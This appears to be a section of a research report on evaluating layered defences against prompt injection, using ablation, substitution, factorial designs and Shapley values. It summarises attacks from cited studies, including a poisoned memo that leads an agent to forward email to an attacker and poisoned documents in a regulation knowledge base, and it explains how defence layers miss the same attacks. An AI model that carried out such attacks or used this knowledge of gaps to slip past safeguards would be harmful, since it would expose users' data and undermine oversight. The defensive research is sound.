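Published studies rarely explain fully what happens to the inputs of a removed stage. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that 16 measure contributions by removing or isolating components. Only *ADR* fully explains what happens to the inputs, and three others do so in part. None of the 19 reports how many of the inputs reaching a later stage are attacks. The survey is a sample, not a systematic review, but it includes several systems in this report.

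The same researchers, at Iskenderun Technical University in Turkey, examined how much the choice matters in BARBICAN, a gateway they built to screen inputs before an agent's tools can act on them. Pattern rules and a score based on meaning decide most inputs. If the score falls between two thresholds, the input goes to the arbitrator, a small neural classifier that labels it malicious or benign. BARBICAN releases an input the arbitrator labels benign only if further conditions also hold. It fails closed, meaning it blocks any input still unresolved at the end.

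The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The complete gateway blocked 80.67% of the attacks and 4.16% of the benign prompts. It sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, and 96.82% of these were attacks.

The researchers first tried deletion, which switches the stage off and sends its inputs somewhere else. They did this in three ways:

| Meaning of "off" | What happens to the arbitrator's inputs | Decisions that change |
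|---|---|---|
| Fail open | They follow the rules for allowed inputs | 674 |
| Fail closed | They stay in review without a verdict | 135 |
| The gateway's own fallback | The gateway treats them as malicious | 12 |

The largest result is 56 times the smallest, although the arbitrator is the same in each case. A normal ablation table might include only the first result, in which the gateway blocks 673 fewer attacks, and readers would conclude that the arbitrator had been catching those attacks.

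When the arbitrator fails open, all 7,453 inputs leave review, where the gateway would have blocked nearly all of them whatever the arbitrator's verdict. A later check still blocks 6,767 of them and lets the other 686 through. The complete gateway also released 12 of those 686, so 674 decisions change. Most of this difference comes from taking the inputs out of review, and very little from losing the arbitrator's judgement.

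The alternative is substitution, which leaves the stage and its routing in place but replaces its verdicts with a constant. Fixing the arbitrator's verdict at "malicious" changed 12 of the gateway's decisions, all from releasing an attack to blocking it. Fixing it at "benign" changed 140, all from blocking an attack to releasing it. The arbitrator therefore did slightly worse than a component that labels everything malicious without reading it.

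A similar problem arises in research on the inner workings of neural networks. Li and Janson (2024), cited in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found that setting a component's output to zero exaggerates its importance, because the rest of the network then receives unusual inputs. They instead replace the output with the constant that least harms the network's performance.

### The most that a stage's verdicts can change

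Substitution also gives an upper limit on the stage's influence. Let B be the set of inputs that reach the stage, and let A be the subset of B that would be released if the stage returned "benign".

The gateway blocks any input that is in B but not in A, regardless of the stage's verdict. A "malicious" verdict blocks it, and a "benign" verdict leaves it unresolved because the other release conditions don't hold, so the gateway still blocks it. If an input is in A, a "malicious" verdict blocks it and a "benign" verdict releases it. Any two versions of the stage, whatever their quality, can therefore lead to different decisions only on inputs in A, and on at most |A| inputs, where |A| is the size of A.

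Fixing the verdict at "malicious" blocks every input in A, and fixing it at "benign" releases them all, so |A| is the number of inputs on which the two runs differ. In BARBICAN, the normal run released 12 of these inputs and blocked the other 140, so |A| = 152. Deleting the layer can change the outcome for more than |A| inputs because it changes the rules that apply to the inputs as well as the verdict.

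The same reasoning limits how much good the stage can do. Divide A into its benign inputs and its attacks. Compared with a constant "malicious" verdict, a real classifier can gain only by releasing benign inputs, so its gain is at most |A_benign|. Compared with a constant "benign" verdict, it can gain only by blocking attacks, so its gain is at most |A_attack|. Its gain over the better of the two constants can't be larger than the smaller of these numbers:

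gain over the better constant ≤ min(|A_benign|, |A_attack|)

All 152 inputs in BARBICAN's A were attacks, so |A_benign| = 0 and even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always returns "malicious". The arbitrator did receive 237 benign inputs, but the gateway's other conditions would not have released any of them.

The limit depends on three assumptions. The release conditions must use only the verdict's label and not, say, the classifier's confidence. The stage must not affect inputs that never reach it. And the system must carry nothing over from one input to the next. BARBICAN meets the last assumption with one exception, which changed at most one decision in the runs on the arbitrator.

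This condition usually fails when an agent works through a task, because a blocked call can lead to another attempt. A team could still hold a judge gate's verdicts fixed during live sessions and compare the outcomes, but the number of affected decisions could exceed |A|. The BARBICAN study doesn't test this, because it classifies prompts and runs no agent tasks. The figure of 152 depends on the study's prompts, about 82% of which come from the project's own generator, though the reasoning behind the limit applies to any set of prompts.

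One stage of *SafeHarness* has even less room to change a decision than BARBICAN's arbitrator. Its input filter sends a text to a language model only if a pattern has already matched. In the version of the code that the researchers inspected, the filter marks the text as suspicious if either the pattern or the model flags it, so the model's verdict can't change the mark. The model also removes suspected instructions from the text before the agent reads it, which may be valuable, but measuring that would require running the whole agent.

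Layers in *SafeHarness* also adjust one another. A detection by the input filter can make the judge gate check later actions more strictly, and a confirmed attack reduces the agent's access to tools. Switching off the input filter would therefore weaken the judge gate too. An operator who plans to remove the filter should count this as part of the causal effect of removing it, and should not read the whole effect as the number of malicious texts that the filter itself removes.

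### Repairing or replacing the classifier

The researchers had a chance to test whether a better arbitrator would help BARBICAN even a little, because they found a fault in the existing one. A wrong setting was corrupting the text before the classifier read it, turning one 29-token input into 51 tokens with "unknown" markers between the words.

They corrected the setting and changed nothing else, an operation they call repair. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random benign prompt, rose from 0.392, which is worse than chance (0.5), to 0.855. But the gateway got slightly worse, blocking 41 fewer attacks. Its recall fell from 80.67% to 80.34%, while its false positive rate stayed at 4.16%.

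Repairing the classifier lowered the gateway's performance because nearly all the inputs were attacks. The faulty classifier had labelled 1,342 inputs benign, and the repaired one labelled 2,747 benign. After the repair, 93.3% of the benign labels were still wrong because so few inputs were benign. The gateway blocked most of the mislabelled attacks but released 53, up from 12, and it released no additional benign inputs.

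The researchers then replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a publicly available classifier. On the inputs that reach the arbitrator, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original on the same machine. It correctly labelled 202 benign inputs, but the gateway released none of them. Only 16 of 25,000 decisions changed, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, a split that could be due to chance.

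Prompt Guard 2 had far more influence in an earlier position. When it supplied the score based on meaning, which helps determine where each input goes next, 1,015 decisions changed. Recall rose to 81.31% and the false positive rate fell to 3.69%. On a separate set of 3,003 records, the share of attacks detected rose from 31.2% to 45.4%. Recall on the main test set fell to 75.94% when Prompt Guard 2 was used in both positions instead of only the earlier one. Its scores in the earlier position had met a release condition that was never met in the original system, so some of the arbitrator's mistaken "benign" verdicts now let attacks through.

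Prompt Guard 2 detected 78.2% of the attacks in the separate set when it ran without BARBICAN, and its false positive rate was slightly below the gateway's. As BARBICAN's arbitrator, it changed none of the gateway's decisions on that set, which could not have been predicted from testing the classifier alone.

The separate set also rules out the simpler explanation that the arbitrator lacked influence only because it received so few benign inputs. Of the genuine user inputs and attacks in that set that reached the arbitrator, only 43.65% were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labelled 114 of the benign inputs, but the gateway still blocked them all, so the release conditions were enough to keep the verdicts from changing the outcome.

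A stage's influence can also disappear when developers change another part of the system. The researchers reran six versions from BARBICAN's history with the same arbitrator model. In the earlier versions, the gateway's list of known attack patterns contained entries from the test set, and a "benign" verdict from the arbitrator could release 4,735 inputs, including 3,309 benign ones. In the next version they tested, after the developers had cleaned the list, the same verdict could release 147 inputs, all of them attacks. A leave-one-out result from before the clean-up would no longer have applied afterwards, even with the same arbitrator.

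### When deletion and substitution agree

BARBICAN is one system, and its strict release conditions make it unusually hard for a classifier to have any influence. The researchers therefore used stored scores to simulate a second chain of filters made from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 blocks inputs with high scores and allows those with low scores. Inputs in between go to another classifier, Llama Guard 3, whose "benign" verdict can release an input if Prompt Guard 2's score is not too high.

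The two chains gave their second classifiers very different inputs:

| | BARBICAN | Public classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs reaching the second classifier | 7,453 | 3,541 |
| Share of these that are attacks | 96.82% | 47.75% |
| Inputs a "benign" verdict can release | 152 | 2,009 |
| Benign inputs among the releasable ones | 0 | 1,231 |
| Decisions changed by fail-open deletion | 674 | 2,253 |

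In the second chain, deletion changed 2,253 decisions and the two substitutions together changed 2,009, so both methods gave roughly the same result. Llama Guard 3's verdicts produced 972 more correct decisions than a constant "malicious" verdict and 519 more than a constant "benign" one.

Chains with a balanced mix of inputs don't always show this agreement, because the release rule also matters. When the researchers varied both the mix and the rule, fail-open deletion changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution if the rule could release only a tenth of the inputs. The ratio was between 1.2 and 1.7 if the rule could release half of them, and between 0.24 and 0.68 if it could release all of them. Deletion can therefore understate or exaggerate the influence of a stage's verdicts, and there is no standard factor for correcting a published result.

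A simulation is weaker evidence than a deployed system, and the balanced cases all came from the main test set, which is mostly synthetic. But deletion and substitution also gave matching results in BARBICAN itself, for the later check that blocks some inputs the gateway had already allowed. The problem with deletion therefore arises only at certain positions in a system, and a team can't tell from the deletion result alone whether its own stage is in one of them.

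The researchers also replaced Llama Guard 3's verdicts with random ones, keeping the share of "malicious" verdicts the same. On the main test set, all 200 random versions did significantly worse than the real classifier. On the separate set, where Llama Guard 3 could barely distinguish attacks from benign inputs (AUC 0.560), only 9 of 200 did significantly worse. If random verdicts perform as well as real ones, either the classifier is close to guessing on those inputs or too few of its verdicts can affect the result. The AUC and the number of releasable inputs show which explanation applies.

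### Choosing the operation

All four operations measure real effects of real changes, and each suits a different decision:

| Operation | Question it answers | What to report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | What would change if we removed this stage? | Where its inputs went, and which outcomes count as a block |
| Substitution | How much do this stage's verdicts matter in its present position? | How many inputs the verdicts can release, and how many of those are benign |
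| Repair | Would fixing this fault improve the whole system? | The stage's accuracy before and after, on the inputs it receives |
| Transplant | Would a better component improve the whole system? | The position of the new component and the threshold it used |

An operator who wants to remove BARBICAN's arbitrator to save time should use deletion, with "off" defined as it will be in production. Based on the test set, if the gateway's own fallback takes over, the gateway would block 12 more attacks and no more legitimate requests, so removing the arbitrator looks sensible. If the inputs fail open instead, the gateway would miss 673 more attacks. Both predictions are causal, and which one applies depends on how the operator removes the stage.

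The definition of a block can matter just as much. The 12 attacks that the arbitrator released ended with "limited" permission, which the researchers counted as a release because the request still ran. Counting it as a block removes almost all of the arbitrator's effect.

Substitution is a good first step for a team thinking of buying a better classifier. It needs only two extra runs, and in BARBICAN it would have shown that no classifier in that position could improve on a constant verdict. The researchers built an automatic test for new versions of a system from this idea and tried it by introducing faults into their simulated chain. When they blocked every release, so that the second classifier's verdicts no longer mattered, the test detected the fault in all 42 configurations. Comparing the system's overall accuracy before and after detected it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's own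 accuracy detected it in none. For faults in the classifier itself, monitoring its accuracy worked better.

Substitution is harder to apply to layers that don't give verdicts, such as a warning in the prompt. A sandbox can be set to refuse or permit everything, but the closest equivalent for a warning is to replace it with neutral text, as Han tried to do with the message label. The experimenter then has to decide what counts as neutral.

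## Testing every combination of layers

An ablation measures a layer's effect with only one set of other layers in place, so the result may not hold when a team adds or removes another layer. A factorial design tests combinations of layers, and a full factorial design tests every combination. The full design includes all the comparisons that one-at-a-time designs make and also shows how each layer's effect depends on the others.

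In *MutMem*, for example, a full factorial design would also have run the untested last layer with the earlier layers switched off, when there was plenty of poison for it to stop.

### Simple effects, main effects and interaction

Suppose an invented agent has two possible layers, a prompt layer and a sandbox, and its attack success rates are known exactly:

| | Sandbox off | Sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
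| Prompt layer off | 40% | 5% |
| Prompt layer on | 20% | 4% |

Write Y(p, s) for these rates. A simple effect is the effect of one layer while the other stays at a fixed setting. Counting a fall in attack success as positive, the prompt layer has two simple effects:

Without the sandbox: Y(0,0) − Y(1,0) = 40 − 20 = 20 points

With the sandbox: Y(0,1) − Y(1,1) = 5 − 4 = 1 point

The prompt layer is therefore worth 20 points if the team adds it first and 1 point if the team adds it last. The sandbox is worth 40 − 5 = 35 points if added first and 20 − 4 = 16 points if added last.

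A main effect is the average of a layer's simple effects:

Prompt layer: ½ × (20 + 1) = 10.5 points

Sandbox: ½ × (35 + 16) = 25.5 points

The interaction is the amount by which one layer's effect changes when the other is switched on:

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 4 − 20 − 5 + 40 = +19 points

The interaction is the same for both layers, since 20 − 1 = 35 − 16 = 19. If the layers' separate effects simply added up, attack success with both would be 40 − 20 − 35 = −15%, which is impossible. The actual rate is 19 points higher because the layers largely stop the same attacks. A negative interaction would mean that the layers together stop more attacks than the sum of their separate effects.

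An operator should expect the prompt layer to give a reduction of 20 points without a sandbox and 1 point with one. The layer's main effect of 10.5 points is the average of these two reductions and doesn't describe any agent in the table. Main effects are useful summaries only when the interaction is small.

Papers also differ in how they define an interaction. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up documents before it answers. The verification step improved a quality score by 0.51 without one of the retrieval features and by 0.27 with it, a difference of −0.24. The paper follows a common convention of halving this difference, so it reports an interaction of −0.12. The sign is negative here because a higher score is better. Comparing that figure directly with an unhalved interaction from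 another paper would understate the overlap by half.

### The size of an interaction depends on the scale

The invented layers can also be compared by the fraction of attacks that get through. The prompt layer alone halves attack success, and the sandbox alone cuts it to an eighth. If each layer let through the same fraction regardless of the other, attack success with both would be

40% × ½ × ⅛ = 2.5%

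The actual figure is 4%. The layers still overlap on this multiplicative scale, but the gap is 1.5 points instead of 19.

The interaction can even have opposite directions on the two scales. If the rate with both layers were 2%, the additive interaction would be +17 points, which indicates overlap. On the multiplicative scale, however, the layers would do better together than expected, since 2% is below 2.5%. A claim that two layers "reinforce each other" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

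Percentage points suit an operator who wants to know how many incidents a layer would prevent. The multiplicative scale suits the common argument that stacked layers multiply their protection. That argument assumes that the layers miss attacks independently, but Yang found that judge gates did not. Readers can calculate the effect on both scales if a paper publishes all four rates.

### Why the split remains a convention

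Together, the two layers reduce attack success by 36 points. Each layer's credit depends on which one we add first. The prompt layer gets 20 points and the sandbox 16 in one order, while the prompt layer gets 1 and the sandbox 35 in the other. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each layer's credit over all possible orders, which gives 10.5 points to the prompt layer and 25.5 to the sandbox.

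With two layers, these are the same as the main effects. With more, the two measures weight the backgrounds differently. For a stack of n layers, the Shapley value of layer i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Y(S) − Y(S with i added) ]

where S runs over every set of the other layers, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of layers in it. Each layer in a four-layer stack has eight possible backgrounds. A main effect gives each a weight of one eighth. The Shapley value gives a quarter each to the bare agent and to the stack with the other three layers on, and a twelfth to each of the remaining six. The calculation also works for things other than defences: *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to credit the attacks from which developers build a defended model.

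Shapley values always add up to the total, give equal credit to two layers with identical effects in every background, and give no credit to a layer that never changes the outcome. These are requirements for a fair division, but a team might reasonably prefer a different one. The 36 points consist of 1 that depends on the prompt layer, 16 that depend on the sandbox, and 19 that either layer prevents on its own. The Shapley value splits the 19 equally. A team could instead credit all 19 to the sandbox because it was there first, or leave them undivided, which is probably clearest for someone deciding which layer to remove.

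More data wouldn't settle how to split the 36 points. The example already assumes that all four rates are known exactly, so every simple effect, main effect and interaction is identified. People who split the points differently can still agree completely about what happens when someone switches a layer on or off.

The 19-point interaction can also obscure what happened to individual attacks. Suppose that each attack always ends the same way under the same setting, and that adding a layer never helps an attack. The interaction then equals the number of attacks that either layer can stop alone, minus the number that only both together can stop. Among 100 attacks, the four rates fit 19 of the first kind and none of the second, or 20 and 1. A team can tell which by running every attack under all four settings and comparing each attack's results.

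### How many settings four layers need

With a prompt layer, a sandbox, a runtime guard and a judge gate, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Settings | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one layer at a time | 5 | Each layer's effect in the full stack |
| Half fraction | 8 | Main effects, if three-way interactions are zero |
| Full factorial | 16 | All simple effects, main effects and interactions |

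In a half fraction, the team runs a carefully chosen half of the combinations. One version uses the eight settings with an even number of layers on: the bare agent, the six pairs and the full stack. Each layer is on in four of them and off in four, so the team can compare the two groups to estimate that layer's main effect.

The missing settings make some effects impossible to separate, which statisticians call aliasing. In each of the eight settings, the prompt layer and the sandbox match (both on or both off) exactly when the guard and the judge gate match. The calculations for the prompt–sandbox and guard–judge interactions are therefore identical. Both give the sum of the two interactions, and more runs of these eight settings cannot separate them. The other four two-way interactions form two such pairs. Each main effect is also mixed with the three-way interaction of the other three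 layers, which is why the design needs the assumption in the table.

This half fraction includes no run with just one layer removed from the full stack, because that would leave an odd number of layers on. Predicting the effect of removing only the judge gate therefore requires further assumptions about the interactions.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used the same kind of half fraction to test four components of a coding agent. From the main effects, the researchers predicted that a combination outside the fraction would perform best, so they added it as an extra setting. This is a sensible way to use a fraction, since the extra runs test the prediction.

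### How many runs an interaction needs

Interactions are harder to measure precisely than main effects. Take a two-by-two design with 100 independent runs in each setting and a true attack success rate of 20% throughout. The standard error, a measure of sampling error, for a single rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The effects have these standard errors:

| Quantity | Calculation | Standard error |
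|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 4 × √4 / 2 | 4 points |
| Simple effect | 4 × √2 | 5.7 points |
| Interaction | 4 × √4 | 8 points |

A main effect averages two simple effects, so it uses all 400 runs and some of the error cancels, whereas an interaction is the difference between the simple effects, so their errors add up. A 95% interval for the interaction would extend almost 16 points either side of the estimate. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 4 points would take 400 runs per setting.

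The +19 in the invented example is large enough to detect with 100 runs per setting. At the example's rates, the standard error is 7 points and the interval runs from about 5 to 33. On the multiplicative scale, the actual 4% is 1.6 times the predicted 2.5%, but the interval for that ratio would run from about 0.4 to 6.3, which is too wide to be of much use. Showing that the ratio is above 1 would take roughly a thousand runs per setting. A small study may therefore establish that two layers overlap in percentage points without settling whether their protection multiplies.

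These figures assume independent runs. Testing the same attacks under every setting can make the comparisons more precise, because differences in difficulty between attacks partly cancel.

### All 32 combinations of an agent's components

The largest of these experiments on agents measured capability rather than safety. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components that developers add to a model through its prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. One of the two benchmarks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 100 questions with each of the 32 combinations. Each combination's score, from 0 to 1, measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

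Liu calculated exact Shapley values, and the main effects follow from the published table of 32 scores:

| Component | Main effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.162 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.012 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.033 | −0.029 |

The complete agent scored 0.210 and the bare one 0.047, a gain of 0.163. The Shapley values add up to this gain, apart from rounding, while the main effects add up to only 0.127. Percentages based on Shapley values need care when some values are negative. Liu reports that tool use "captures 70% of total scaffold value", but this calculation treats negative values as positive. Tool use's Shapley value is 109% of the net gain. Part of that value may come from the command for submitting an answer, which agents without tools did not have.

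The results seem to conflict on how much interactions between components matter. A model with only the five main effects explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores, and adding all ten two-way interactions made it worse at predicting scores left out of the fit. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. But Liu also found components that raised the score in some combinations and lowered it in others. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

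The good fit is weaker evidence for independence than it looks. Tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation in the published scores, so a model could explain most of the 92% even if it were entirely wrong about the other four components. Similarly, in a defence stack with one dominant layer, the weaker layers could interact strongly with one another and barely affect the overall fit.

The evidence for reversals is also weak, because the full grid used only one random seed, which sets the random choices in a run. Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten seeds. The combination that scored 0.254 in the grid averaged 0.170 across the ten seeds. Adding reflection to planning, tools and structured reasoning raised the score by 0.107 in the grid but lowered it by 0.011 across ten seeds. Tools alone fell from 0.284 to 0.233 but still scored higher than the complete agent, which averaged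 0.177 (p = 0.023). The ten-seed results therefore support the claim that the complete agent is not the best one, but they do not support every interaction in the grid.

Counting many interactions doesn't solve this problem. Liu compared a component's effect in a smaller and a larger combination 325 times, and the effect was greater in the larger one in 183 comparisons (56%). But all 325 comparisons use the same 32 scores, with each score appearing in about 41 comparisons on average. A resampling test that accounted for this overlap gave an interval for the proportion that included 50%, so Liu doesn't claim that the proportion differs from chance.

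Results on the other benchmark, the mathematics test GSM8K, show why testing every combination helps in choosing a configuration. The best combination, which was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, answered 43% of questions correctly, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone. Liu claims that every first addition to tools lowered accuracy, so a developer who started there and added one component at a time would have stopped immediately. The published table contradicts this, because adding reflection raised accuracy to 33%, and adding structured reasoning next would have reached the best combination.

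### A factorial study of memory attacks

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) reports a large factorial experiment on attacks that pass through an agent's long-term memory. In the first session, the agent retrieves a planted document that looks like a company compliance memo and saves its rule to memory. The rule tells the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside monitor, which the attacker controls. After two harmless sessions, the user asks for a project status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends a copy to the attacker. All the tools are simulated.

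The experiment tested nine open-weight models under seven conditions (no defence and six single defences), each with and without an attack. Running each combination 40 times gave 5,040 runs. Two of the defences filter the user's input, two check retrieved documents, and one adds security rules to the system prompt. The sixth, Memory Sandbox, removes the tool for reading stored facts, so despite its name it restricts the agent's tools rather than confining executed actions.

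For seven models, attack success was 100% under each of the first five defences and 0% under Memory Sandbox. The other two models seemed to show strong interactions between model and defence. The security rules reduced attack success from 100% to 0% for Qwen-3.5-122B but had no effect on any other model. For QwQ-32B, Memory Sandbox raised attack success from 0% to 100%, because the model retrieved the planted document again. Neither result recurred when Leong repeated the tests in a fresh environment.

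The 40 runs did not reveal this because they measured the stability of one result in one environment and were not independent tests. The models ran at temperature 0, so they chose the most likely next word and gave nearly the same response each time. Every combination with an attack produced 0 or 40 successes, except for one with 39, where a run timed out.

Dependence between runs also affects the pooled figures. Memory Sandbox had an attack success rate of 11.1% over 360 runs, with a reported interval of 8.3% to 14.8%, but all 40 successes came from one model, QwQ-32B. Treating the result as one failure among nine models gives an interval from about 2% to 43%. Even this interval assumes that the models are an independent random sample, but Leong selected them for being vulnerable, and six are from the Qwen family. Leong therefore limits the conclusions to the models tested.

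The experiment never combined two defences, so it can't show how one defence changes another's effect. A smaller follow-up comes closer. For GPT-5.1, Leong removed the memory tool in the final session, either alone or together with the tool for searching documents:

| | Document search available | Document search removed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tool available | 50 of 50 attacks succeeded | Not tested |
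| Memory tool removed | 74 of 99 | 0 of 285 |

In the 50 successful attacks with both tools available, the agent never searched the documents in the final session, so removing the search alone would probably have changed little. If the missing rate, for removing only the search, is 100%, the interaction is 0 − 75 − 100 + 100 = −75 points, the opposite of the overlap between the invented prompt layer and sandbox. Each restriction closes one route to the attacker's instruction, and the attack fails reliably only when both are closed. An evaluator who tested the restrictions separately would greatly underestimate their joint effect.

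The −75 is only an illustration, because it depends on an untested setting. Leong did the 50 runs with both tools later than the others, after fixing a bug in the memory software, and warns against treating the differences as exact effect sizes. Leong found that a prohibition in the prompt stopped all 50 attacks on GPT-5.1 while the memory tool was available, but did not test the prohibition with that tool removed.

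### Every combination of three defence layers

The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests every combination of its defences on a question-answering system that runs no tools. The attacks planted false documents in the system, which answers questions about UK building standards. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's value, such as a wrong staircase width, and left out the correct one.

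The retrieval layer excludes text from documents that are not on an approved list. The graph layer checks the system's map of entities and their relations against known values. The generation layer compares each answer with the sources it cites and withholds what it can't confirm. All eight combinations answered the same 72 attacked questions three times:

| Layers on | Attack success | Correct answers | Refusals |
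|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 44.9% | 0% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 84.3% | 0.9% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 19.4% | 76.9% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 6.9% | 68.5% |
| All three | 0% | 16.7% | 79.6% |

The retrieval layer raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 points on its own, but by only 14.8 points when the generation layer was also on. The interaction is −28.7 points, because the generation layer withholds many of the answers that the retrieval layer has made correct. The graph layer's effects on the share of correct answers never exceeded 2.8 points in either direction. The undefended system's share varied more than that across three repeats, from 38.9% to 47.2%, so this experiment can't distinguish the graph layer's effect from noise.

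The credit for each layer depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Based on the eight attack success rates, the Shapley values are 9.3 points for retrieval, 6.7 for generation and −0.2 for the graph layer, which makes the generation layer look responsible for over 40% of the protection. For correct answers, the values are +26.8 for retrieval, −52.4 for generation and +0.2 for the graph layer. The generation layer prevents wrong answers by preventing most answers, including correct ones. A factorial analysis of attack success alone would miss this, as an ablation would.

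The thesis's design provides an estimate of each layer's effect for each combination of the other two, which is what an operator of this system would need. The thesis concludes that the layers interacted so strongly that "the contribution of each cannot be isolated", but that is true only if a layer's contribution means a single number that applies in every setting.

Comparable tests on agents that use tools are still incomplete. Han's two-by-two experiment compared weak and strong message labels, with and without a forged line in the attack, so it shows how one defence interacts with an attack rather than with another defence. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested four defences for systems of several agents, each alone and all together, and reports that the four together reduced injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The paper describes one of them, anomaly detection, as catching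 attempts that bypass the other three. Measuring how many it catches would require testing those three without it, which is one of the ten combinations the paper omits.

Some designs appear to test every combination of layers but don't. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* found 40 weaknesses in a server with no defences, 25 with a refusal filter, 6 with resource limits and none with the full stack. Treating these results as a two-by-two design gives an interaction of +9, but the full stack also had two controls besides the filter and limits, and the figure includes their effects. Singh and Srinivasa's combined condition had a similar problem because it added a mediator.

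### Is a full factorial worth the cost?

A full factorial of four layers has more than three times as many settings as a one-at-a-time design, but it doesn't need three times as many runs. Suppose a team can afford 1,600 independent runs and the attack success rate is around 20% in every setting. The standard errors would be:

| Quantity | 5 settings, 320 runs each | 16 settings, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
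| Effect of removing one layer from the full stack | 3.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Main effect of a layer | Not identified | 2 points |
| Interaction of two layers, averaged over the other two | Not identified | 4 points |

Every run in the factorial contributes to the estimate of every main effect and interaction. The one-at-a-time design gives more precise estimates for the full stack because it uses all its runs there. If a team only needs to decide whether to remove the judge gate, testing two settings with 800 runs each would be better still. The factorial is more useful when several layers might change, or when other teams will apply the results to different stacks.

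The number of settings becomes an obstacle with longer stacks. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which attackers try to manipulate AI operators of a simulated industrial plant, has ten optional guardrail layers. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although some layers depend on others and can't all be switched freely. A standard fractional design with 32 settings can separate the ten main effects from all two-way interactions, and one with 128 can also separate the two-way interactions from one another. Both designs assume that higher-order interactions are negligible. The experiment in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* offers mild support for this assumption, since it found no three-way or four-way interaction distinguishable from zero, but it measured answer quality with no attacker involved. An attack with three possible routes, each closed by a different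 layer, would produce a three-way interaction of the kind these designs assume is negligible.

Calculating the combinations from each layer's separate results takes much less work than testing them, but the assembled system may behave differently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined six defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. If an attack had to defeat each defence separately, 1.3% of the harmful requests would have got through, but 6.3% did when the researchers attacked the assembled system. In 300 paired comparisons, the assembled system failed 17 times when the calculation predicted success, and succeeded twice when the calculation predicted failure. Calculated combinations are most reliable when all the layers rate the same fixed actions, but a team should still test at least the combinations it might deploy.

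Every extra combination also needs a check that its layers work together. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for an agent's memory, separately and stacked. When stacked, one defence could no longer reach the stored memories and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed it before the reported runs. They point out that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

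## Measuring the whole stack instead of dividing it

Some researchers measure what gets past all the layers together instead of dividing credit among them. A harmful action does damage only if every layer misses it, so a stack's safety depends on how often all its layers miss the same action. On this view, a team should judge a new layer by how many of the existing stack's misses it catches. A runtime guard that catches 90% of attacks adds nothing if the judge gate already catches the same 90%, while a guard that catches only 5% may be well worth having if the gate misses all of those.

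*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each protection is a slice of cheese and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. Harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up, and measuring one slice at a time can't show where that happens.

### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it formally, if layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all n layers with probability

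m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then miss 1% together, and three would miss 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the layers have no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

Software engineers once relied on the same argument. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and the computer uses the output most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version ran on the same million random tests.

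Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such tests, based on the published failure rates. Some programmers had made the same mistake without any contact. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees.

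Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming also disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the mathematical case against assuming independence doesn't depend on that dispute.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written programs will tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The average failure rate is p = E[θ], where E means the average over inputs. Two versions chosen separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so on average

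P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The multiplication argument gives only p². The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above p².

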